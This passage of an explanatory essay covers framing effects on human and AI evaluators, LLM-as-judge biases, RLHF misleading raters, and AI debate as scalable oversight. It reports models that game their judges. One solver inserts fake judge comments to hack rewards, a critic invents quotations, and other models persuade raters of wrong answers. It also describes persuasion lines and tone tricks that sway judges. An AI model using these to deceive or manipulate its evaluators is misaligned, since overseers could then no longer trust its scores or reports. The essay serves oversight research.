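| Balanced article | 63.5% |
| Warning about false balance, then the article | 70.0% |
| Statement of the 97% figure, then the article | 86.1% |
| Both the statement and the warning, then the article | 83.9% |

The balanced article moved people 5.4 points further from the truth, a small effect (d of about 0.24) that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046). It had no significant effect on the other five measures, which included acceptance of human-caused warming and support for climate policies. The control group was already 28 points too low, so the article added modestly to an existing error.

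The experiment also had no group that read only the mainstream scientists, which is the comparison that matters most here, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from adding the dissenters. *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016) describes several studies that did include one-sided articles, about the discredited link between vaccines and autism. Readers of the balanced versions perceived more disagreement among experts. Other research has been less consistent. In one study, a comment from a dissenting expert had no reliable effect, and in another, conflicting articles made readers more uncertain about one issue but less uncertain about a second.

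An obvious remedy is to let both sides speak and also report how many experts support each. The 86.1% in the table suggests that this helps a lot. Koehler tested whether it works completely, using real reviews by film critics and real opinions from panels of economists. All participants saw the full count of experts on each side. Some also saw one comment from an expert on each side, and Koehler told them how he had chosen the comments.

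The comments added almost no information about the balance of opinion beyond the count, yet they changed people's answers. Participants who read them distinguished less between issues where the experts largely agreed and issues where the experts were divided. They saw less agreement overall and were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where agreement was high.

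In the log-odds model, two equally strong frames leave the judge's belief where it was. Koehler's participants should have stayed with the count, but they drifted away from it. He suggests several possible reasons, though his experiments did not set out to choose between them:

- People are bad at allowing for how someone selected the evidence. In an older experiment, viewers of an interview with a cruel prison guard thought worse of prison guards in general, even when they knew that the guard was unusual.
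- Two opposing comments may lead people to think of the question as having two halves, which pulls their estimates towards 50%.
- Open disagreement may make people feel less certain about everything connected with the issue.
- Two comments that seem to cancel out may dilute the better information next to them.

Hearing both sides can make people less confident and still improve their judgment. Koehler cites a 1996 study he did with Lyle Brenner and Amos Tversky, in which people read arguments from a legal case and predicted how jurors would decide it. Those who read both sides were less confident but more accurate than those who read only one. Some of that gain in accuracy was to be expected, because the jurors had also heard both sides. The people who read one side were more confident even though they knew they were missing the other side's arguments.

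## How easily is a lone evaluator of AI work swayed by how the work is presented?

A lone evaluator is a person or AI model that judges a piece of work after hearing only one party's presentation of it, such as an AI agent's summary of software it wrote.

Developers use such evaluators in training and testing. In training, an AI system typically writes two or more answers to the same question, and an evaluator scores them or picks the best. Developers often train another model, called a reward model, to predict these ratings, because people can't rate millions of answers. Then they adjust the AI system to write more of the kind of answer that scores well. When the ratings come from people, researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In testing, an evaluator scores the finished system's answers, and developers use the scores to compare systems or decide whether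 one is safe to release.

One-sided presentation can reach an evaluator in several ways. The answer may sound confident, cite sources or claim that an expert has checked it, and the evaluator's instructions may stress one concern over others. An AI judge may also see the score given to an earlier version of the work. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) notes that this can happen when a system revises its work in rounds.

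Even a small bias matters in training. Suppose an evaluator chooses the more confident of two equally good answers 55% of the time. That would hardly affect a single decision, but over 1,000 comparisons the evaluator would choose the more confident answer about 550 times. Unlike random errors, a steady preference doesn't average out over many comparisons, so training would make the system sound more confident without making it more accurate.

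### Endorsements, citations and majorities

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports one of the broadest recent tests of AI judges. The researchers had 15 judges compare pairs of answers, where the researchers already had reason to consider one answer better. They then changed something that shouldn't matter, such as adding a citation, and had the judges compare the answers again. Seven judges were ordinary language models, two from 2024 and five from 2026. The other eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text.

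AI judges sometimes change their verdicts for no apparent reason, so the researchers also sent each unchanged pair twice. Their measure of bias is

$$E = (\text{share of verdicts changed by the cue}) - (\text{share changed by plain repetition})$$

If a judge changes 15 of 100 verdicts when a citation is added and 4 of 100 when it sees the same pair again unchanged, $E$ is 11 percentage points.

Some well-known biases have nearly disappeared from ordinary language models. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two models from 2024, and at most 6 for the models from 2026, after subtracting the changes expected by chance. The newer models also mostly ignored claims that most people preferred the worse answer. When told that 90% of people preferred one answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that popularity does not measure accuracy and chose the other,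 which was better.

The typed decision models did worse. All eight were sensitive to order, and five were also sensitive to claimed majorities. Two of the eight are adapted versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the language models in the test. A claimed majority changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen itself, and 26 and 27 in 100 for the adapted versions. Developers still have a reason to use typed decision models, because a typical one costs about a thirty-seventh as much per judgment as a language model from 2026. Switching to these cheaper judges could therefore bring back a bias that has diminished in the best ones.

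Citations are the closest match to source credibility, but here they made an answer less likely to be chosen. The researchers had a language model invent a book, web address or quotation to support an answer. The typical typed decision model chose the better answer 66% of the time without a citation, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer did. The language models from 2026 also chose good answers less often when those answers carried an invented citation. It's hard to call this a mistake, since some of the citations were absurd, such as one that had Nelson Mandela commenting on the last step in a question about a bird leaving its nest.

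In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI judges score maths solutions one at a time. The solutions contained deliberate errors, and the judges rated their correctness from 0 to 5, with and without an added line of persuasion. Adding the claim that a mathematics expert had validated the solution raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores by an average of 4.6% across six sets of questions, but lowered GPT-4o's by about 1%. Adding the claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's scores by 4.5%.

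These endorsements resemble source credibility only loosely. In the hate-group rally experiment, readers had reason to think the better newspaper was more reliable, whereas here the only evidence of an expert's approval was the claim in the answer itself. The most effective line was a claim that the judge's own past assessments supported this kind of reasoning. It had no counterpart in the political experiments, and it raised scores by about 3% on average across the four judges with detailed results.

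On a five-point scale, 3% is about 0.1 points, which is small compared with the judges' ordinary errors. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave the flawed solutions an average of 4.15 out of 5 without any persuasive lines. Combining two persuasive lines had more effect, raising one Qwen model's scores by up to 10.6%. All 14 judges are now old models, and the results on claimed majorities suggest that newer ones would resist at least some of these lines.

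### Length

Older AI judges had a reputation for preferring long answers. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers with redundant sentences and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the padding, but all five language models from 2026 marked it down. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three models favored longer answers even when the extra text was filler, Claude favored shorter ones, and length had little effect on GPT-4o's choices. When the extra length made the answer complete, all of these models chose it at least 88% of the time.

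These results are not evidence about repeated frames. Padding repeats some points, but it also adds words that obscure the argument, and a long answer may make each point only once. In the framing experiments, repetition meant that people met the same consideration again in a separate message, sometimes days later. A comparable test would have a judge read the same claim in an AI agent's plan, progress notes and final summary.

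### Tone and explanation

Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone had the largest effects in Lukassen and colleagues' study. When the better answer was rewritten in one of these tones, the typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the language models from 2026.

Some of these changes in verdict may reflect good judgment. Both answers in each pair reached the correct result, and one was better only because it was clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite of a sum about car prices began, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?", and a judge might have been right to prefer the calmer answer. Some rewrites changed almost every language model's verdict while others changed almost none, so the rewriting may have made particular answers less clear.

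*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) comes closer to varying the strength of a frame. It kept an image, a question and an answer fixed and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges about as much as deliberate persuasion did. An AI system can therefore mislead its evaluator without trying to, by explaining a wrong answer in good faith.

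Presentation seems to matter most when the judge is unsure. The typed decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. These figures exclude tone and citations on the better answer. Similarly, people in the Swedish news experiment were swayed less if they were certain of their beliefs at the start.

### The consequences of a verdict

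The judge's instructions can also contain a frame. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three AI judges decide whether each of 1,520 answers was safe. In some runs, the instructions included a short notice about the consequences of the scores, such as retraining or permanent shutdown for systems that scored badly. The notice resembles a political frame because it stresses one consideration without changing the answers.

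The judges generally became more lenient. In the most extreme case, the share of a set of borderline answers that a version of DeepSeek-R1 marked as unsafe fell from 33.1% under neutral instructions to 23.3% after a notice that highly rated systems would go to millions of users. If anything, that notice should have made a sensible judge stricter.

Gupta and colleagues put the average drop at about 3 percentage points, but their detailed tables imply a smaller one. Averaged over all the notices and types of answer, the drop was 2.7 points on one set of safety prompts and only 0.5 on another. Part of the drop was an improvement, since the judges had been marking some harmless answers as unsafe. The drop is more worrying for borderline answers in the first set, where it averaged 5.9 points.

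Reading the judge's reasoning wouldn't have exposed the influence. The researchers searched the reasoning behind 4,560 of DeepSeek-R1's judgments for words connected with the notices, such as "retrain" and "shut down", and found none.

The wording of even neutral instructions can affect an evaluation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two sets of instructions with the same meaning produced different majority verdicts on several of ten questions. *FramingQA* (2026) found that question-answering models responded inconsistently to the same facts when the question presupposed a different conclusion. Both effects are closer to the wording effects of the disease problem than to emphasis effects.

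### People who rate AI output

The clearest evidence on human raters comes from an older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which compared people's ratings of a model before and after RLHF, with no one arguing against the model's answers. Training raised approval by 9.4% on a question-answering task and by 14.3% on a programming task, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On the question-answering task, raters also became more likely to be 100% confident that a wrong answer was correct.

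The developers in this experiment rewarded the model for what raters liked, without intending to deceive anyone, and a convincing argument for a wrong answer earned nearly the same reward as a good answer. A model trained with a better reward misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, suspects something similar of a system trained two years later, though this is one user's impression and not a measurement. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will value, whether or not the user wanted it.

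Experiments on political persuasion show how much AI can influence people who have no known correct answers to check its claims against. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to persuade made it up to 27% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

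Participants in these conversations could object, but no second speaker argued against the AI. The figures therefore describe one-sided exposure and may overstate how much the same AI would influence people when facing a capable opponent.

### What a lone evaluator can do about it

Telling the evaluator to be impartial is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't work well. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to disregard the order of the answers, but the order still biased all eight typed decision models. Hwang and colleagues told a Qwen model to ignore any attempts at persuasion. This reduced the effect of some persuasive lines, but not of appeals to the judge's role or to the effort behind a solution.

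People also seem to need a more specific instruction. In a 1984 study of how people assess evidence on the death penalty, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found that asking participants to be fair did little, but asking them to consider how they would have judged each study if its results had pointed the other way reduced their bias. An AI judge could easily follow the same instruction, though it may not help an AI just because it helped people.

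Asking the judge to reason step by step has produced mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) favours it, but in Hwang and colleagues' test, step-by-step reasoning tended to make the bias worse because the judge used the persuasive line in its own justification.

Splitting the judgment into separate criteria, as a rubric does, clearly reduced bias in only one of the eight typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested. They asked one question for each of six criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness, and averaged the answers. Average bias fell from 11.8 to 7.7 points in that model, stayed the same in another, and rose in the other six, mostly by very little. A pleasant tone can presumably raise the score on every criterion at once.

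*Judging the Judges* tested 20 combinations of model and remedy. Only two improvements remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests, but both were substantial, at 11.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

A developer can completely cancel the bias from the order of two answers by having the judge compare them in both orders and averaging the results. This works because there are only two orders and a program can produce both. There is no equivalent way to reverse a selective summary. To balance one that dwells on the tests that passed, someone would have to find out what it left out.

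An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by checking the work against a reference answer or testing the software, because the presentation can't change the results. Anthropic built AI agents to look for ways of correcting faults such as deception in other models. It used safety benchmarks to judge whether a method had worked, so an agent had little to gain from describing its method well. But an agent can drop a requirement that no test covers and still pass every test.

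### When there is nothing to check

Safety research often lacks such checks, because the value of a project may not be clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well AI models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, experienced researchers rated them, and the final benchmark has 92 pairs on which the researchers' preferences were fairly clear. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another researcher.

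The other models scored as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

Models of roughly the same generation can do well when they are scored on results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), AI models and human experts both designed a series of machine learning experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. Designing an experiment is a different skill from judging a proposal, but the contrast makes it unlikely that the judges on TASTE failed because they didn't understand machine learning.

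*TASTE* is an imperfect measure of judgment because its answer key consists of researchers' opinions, which may be wrong about which project would succeed. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

TASTE didn't vary how the proposals were presented. But if presentation mostly affects close decisions, it should have the most influence on proposals like these, where judges have little else to base a decision on. Gupta and colleagues' results on borderline answers also suggest this.

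Human researchers found the task hard too. When they rated proposals alone, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the judgments they were strongly confident in. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%. Some of the original disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, a mistake someone working alone might never notice.

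## Do judges do better with two AI debaters than with one AI adviser?

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check unaided. Two AI systems answer the same question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. Developers train both systems to win, and only one can, so each has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

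In their example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an express passport takes only two weeks. Without that last reply, the traveller would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason.

In most experiments on political framing, the two frames raise separate considerations, and neither includes a reply to the other. The debate proposal relies on debaters being able to reply to each other.

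### How a short debate can settle a long question

Suppose one system claims that there are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and the judge has no time to count them. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The two systems then repeat the process on that half. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

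Irving and colleagues show that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing two systems debate perfectly. PSPACE covers everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. When one system presents an answer with supporting evidence, the same judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

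The proposal assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This holds in the prime number debate because if the total is false, the figure for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent can work out which one. For questions that people argue about in words, Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as something to test. In the earlier log-odds illustration, the assumption means that the true side has the stronger frame.

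In their own experiment, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels of the image. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two systems arguing for different digits chose them. The systems could not lie about the pixels they revealed, so the experiment was closer to the economists' models of verifiable evidence than to an argument in words.

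### One adviser, assigned or free to choose

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for testing whether a second debater helps. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. They intended this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the rater can't tell a true answer from a false but convincing one.

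*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is in much the same position. But an ordinary chatbot doesn't defend wrong answers half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 90% of the time, compared with only 50% when researchers assign the answers.

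Assigned consultancy therefore tests whether judges can spot a bad case, but judges who do better with debate than with assigned consultancy might still do worse than they would with an ordinary adviser. Researchers can also compare debate with a judge who answers alone, to see whether the debaters help at all.

### People as judges

The largest recent comparison with human judges is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. People gave a first answer, went through three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and answered again. The AI systems had reference documents to cite, and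 the researchers assigned the adviser's side at random.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The adviser's average effect was small because it helped and harmed by similar amounts. Pooling the detailed results, people ended up right 84% of the time when the adviser defended the truth and 37% of the time when it defended a falsehood. We can use these figures to estimate how good an adviser would have to be to match the debates. If it defends the truth in a share $q$ of cases, the two are equal when

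$$0.84q + 0.37(1-q) = 0.70$$

This gives a $q$ of about 0.70. If people responded the same way to an adviser that chose its own side, they would do better with it than with a debate once it was right more than about 70% of the time. The true threshold could be higher, because an adviser may defend a wrong answer more convincingly when it chose that answer itself. Still, debate seems most useful when a single adviser would often be wrong, or when its mistakes would be especially harmful.

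The effect also depended on what people already believed. Judges with mainstream views reached 71.1% accuracy with debate and 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptics reached 69.0% and 64.3%, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. One reason is that mainstream judges seem to have trusted the adviser more. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, only 39.5% kept it, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics.

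*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only funded exploratory research. Each person took part in only one session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a single adviser.

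The rise is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started so far below 50% that guessing at random after reading would have raised its accuracy by about 9 points. The groups were also small (the percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group), so the 9-point gap between their final scores has a margin of error of about 15 points. A separate group provides some evidence that reading debates helps. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read debates and before they discussed them with others, although this wasn't significant after correcting for the number of tests.

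Together, the two studies suggest that debate helps people by perhaps 10 points compared with an adviser that is wrong half the time. In both studies, people who read a debate still gave many wrong answers.

One possible reason is that judges respond to how arguments are presented as well as to the arguments themselves. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who was guilty in short detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches to make them wordier, fill them with jargon, include logical fallacies or return to a point made early on, and left the opponent's speeches unchanged. Among 369 human judges, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the altered side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

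That figure is the change from the unaltered debate, so moving the tricks from one side to the other would change the result by about 17 points. The result may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. The opponent also had no chance to respond to the new speeches. Only 30% of the human judges correctly identified the altered side, but they chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), so an opponent who could say "that is a false choice" might have undone some of the damage.

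People were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This could be a primacy effect, but the truthful side may instead have had an easier case in the two stories where it went first. There were only four stories, and the speaking order within each one was fixed.

### AI models as judges

When the judge is another AI model, as it often is in training, the results are more mixed. Carro and colleagues gave their statements to several AI judges, with these results:

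| Judge | Accuracy alone | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew the answers, so the debaters had little to add but could still talk them out of a right answer. Consultancy did no better, lowering Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

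Carro and colleagues also instructed the judges to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy barely changed after a debate, but it rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with a true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with a false one. In both cases the judge moved further towards what it already believed, much as Hungarian voters accepted only their own party's arguments about the nuclear plant. Not every model did this. Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, though it was still wrong about four times out of five.

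*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and then defended it. In the debates, a second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. Neither copy was assigned an answer to defend, so the condition without the second copy was open consultancy. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct.

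The table shows gains in percentage points of macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the solution for itself.

| Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Checked, one adviser | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
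| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the first three rows, most of the improvement came from judges spotting wrong solutions. They accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, without rejecting many more good ones. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most in the example of the AI agent that quietly drops a requirement, because it rewards the agent for dropping it.

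Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at recognising mistakes and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the last two rows, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the speakers had said. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, we can't tell whether meeting just one would have been enough. Five pairings are also too few to establish a general rule.

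A second speaker made some judges check less, which is worrying. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found something similar when AI agents work together. Agents in teams checked less than single agents and more often ignored or deflected problems, and having them critique one another did not reliably help. Those agents were colleagues rather than opponents, so the study didn't test debate, but it gives reason to doubt that adding a critic is enough if nobody has to act on the criticism.

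### When the judge can't see the evidence

Earlier experiments help explain why debate does well in some studies and not in others. In one of the first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues showed people one written argument for the right answer to a question about a long passage and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't make them more accurate. The researchers then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and people were still about as accurate as those who saw no arguments.

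Michael and colleagues got a better result with questions of the same kind. Their debaters, some of them members of New York University's debate team, had read a science fiction story that the judge could not see. They could reveal short passages, which the website marked as genuine quotations. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies.

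In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, and again marked which quotations matched the story. The table shows how often judges were right in each study.

| Debaters and judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters, human judges | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
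| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, human judges | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters, AI judges | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The exception is the second row, where debate and consultancy tied. The AI debaters in that study were poor at finding useful quotations and often repeated the same ones. They were also unconvincing when they argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the AI adviser defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. By contrast, the skilled human advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time when they defended a wrong answer.

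A judge who can't see the story gains a lot from a debater who can quote from it, but that gain may be weak evidence that debate helps a judge reason better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with nine tasks, only some of which hid a text from the AI judge. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine. When the judge could not see the text, debate also beat the judge answering alone, but it did not beat letting the judge read the text. On mathematics, science and logic questions where nothing was hidden, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone.

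This pattern fits the newer studies fairly well. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters reference documents, and debate improved people's accuracy. Carro and colleagues gave theirs none, and AI judges that already knew most of the answers usually gained nothing. The main exception is the pairings in which debate helped on code and logic, even though the judge saw both the problem and the solution. In those tasks, the critic could give the judge something specific to check, such as an input that made the program fail.

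In the 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also let the AI systems choose which answer to argue for. With one adviser, the judge was as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. When a second system argued against the first, the judge accepted right answers slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Adding an opponent may therefore help if the adviser makes serious mistakes but hurt if it is nearly always right.

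### How much does the reply matter?

With two debaters instead of one adviser, the judge also hears a case for the other answer, and each side can respond to the other. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael separated these two changes in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) by including what they call double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but the two advisers don't see each other's arguments. Double consultancy corresponds to dual exposure in the framing experiments.

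| | One adviser | One adviser for each answer, no replies | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Harder questions | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Hearing a second case accounted for nearly all of the gain on the easier questions and about 60% of it on the harder ones, where replies may also have helped. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit, and that later rounds neither helped nor hurt.

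Replies may matter more when the judge would otherwise decide too soon. In about a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge had stopped after one round, before the honest debater could answer the dishonest one. Removing replies just because they rarely change the average verdict would therefore be risky.

### Does skill favour the truth?

Debaters will become more persuasive as AI improves. Whether this helps the judge depends on whether the extra skill helps both sides equally. Khan and colleagues studied this by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and having a model pick the most persuasive. Debaters were generally more convincing when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall skill. Judges therefore became more accurate as two equally skilled debaters improved. With a single adviser, judges became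 less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive.

This result gives some support to the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and it counts against relying on one adviser. However, it comes from questions about short stories with verified quotations, where a debater who defends the truth can usually find a sentence that supports it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives the choice between two immigration policies as a case where misleading arguments might let a compelling lie win.

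Selecting the best of 16 drafts is also much weaker than training, in which a system can discover new ways to influence the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model judged whether its answers were right, and those verdicts served as the reward. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

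Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver had learned to include comments falsely attributed to the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. When the researchers also trained a critic to argue that the solutions were wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A solver rewarded according to the real answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic raised the peak by only 2 points, but preventing the later decline matters more, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

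The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long arguments, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and accused the solver of mistakes it hadn't made, and the judge often believed it. Giving the solver a chance to reply restored much of the lost accuracy.

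In a further test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to recognise correct solutions when trained directly on that task. Recognising the right answer was apparently easier than convincing the judge of it, so how much a debater gains from being right depends partly on the judge.

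### Arguments too long to refute

Even a skilled, honest debater with an attentive judge may be unable to refute a false case. In the prime number debate, the opponent could work out which half of the count was wrong. Suppose instead that a system defends a false conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and that neither it nor its honest opponent can find that step. The opponent can tell that the argument contains a mistake, but if it has to point to one step, it has only a one in a thousand chance of choosing the right one.

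Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent can only guess, so the judge never gets a specific false claim to check. The judge also can't take the opponent's word that something is wrong, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, still breaks its argument into steps. Its opponent, the estimator, now only estimates the probability that each step is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then chooses a step and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that step.

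In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover that can't tell which step is false also can't tell which estimate is badly wrong, so it has no good way to challenge them. Yet together the estimates allow for one false step, which is enough to cast doubt on the conclusion. The prover's ignorance of its own mistake protected it in an ordinary debate, but doesn't help it here.

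The difficulty is that small doubts can also sink a true argument. If each of 1,000 true steps gets a probability of 99.9% and the doubts are independent, the chance that all of them are true comes out at

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The mathematical guarantee therefore assumes that an honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion holds despite small errors in the estimates. This seems reasonable for a claim with several independent lines of support, but less so for a long proof or a computer program, where a single mistake can invalidate the whole result.

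Most of the experiments with judges gave obfuscated arguments little chance to appear. Questions about a short story seldom need an argument with many steps. Of the roughly 24 human debates that judges got wrong, Michael and colleagues classed only about one as confusing. An AI system defending 100,000 lines of its own code would have far more places to hide a mistake, and could also miss one itself.

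## What would a debate need for the rival frame to protect the judge?

The experiments on political framing suggest five rules for a debate between AI systems. Researchers have tested parts of some of these rules on AI debates or AI judges. The rest is inference from how people respond to political arguments.

| Finding from framing experiments | Rule for a debate | Evidence from AI debates and AI judges |
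|---|---|---|
| The stronger frame usually wins | Match the debaters' skill | Better debaters win more often |
| An opinion formed after one side can survive the reply | Ask for no verdict until both sides have spoken | Mostly inference |
| Order can favour the first frame or the last | Swap or randomise the speaking order | Order changes verdicts, in both directions |
| Repeating a strong frame adds some influence | Give both sides the same length | A word limit stopped one critic from dominating |
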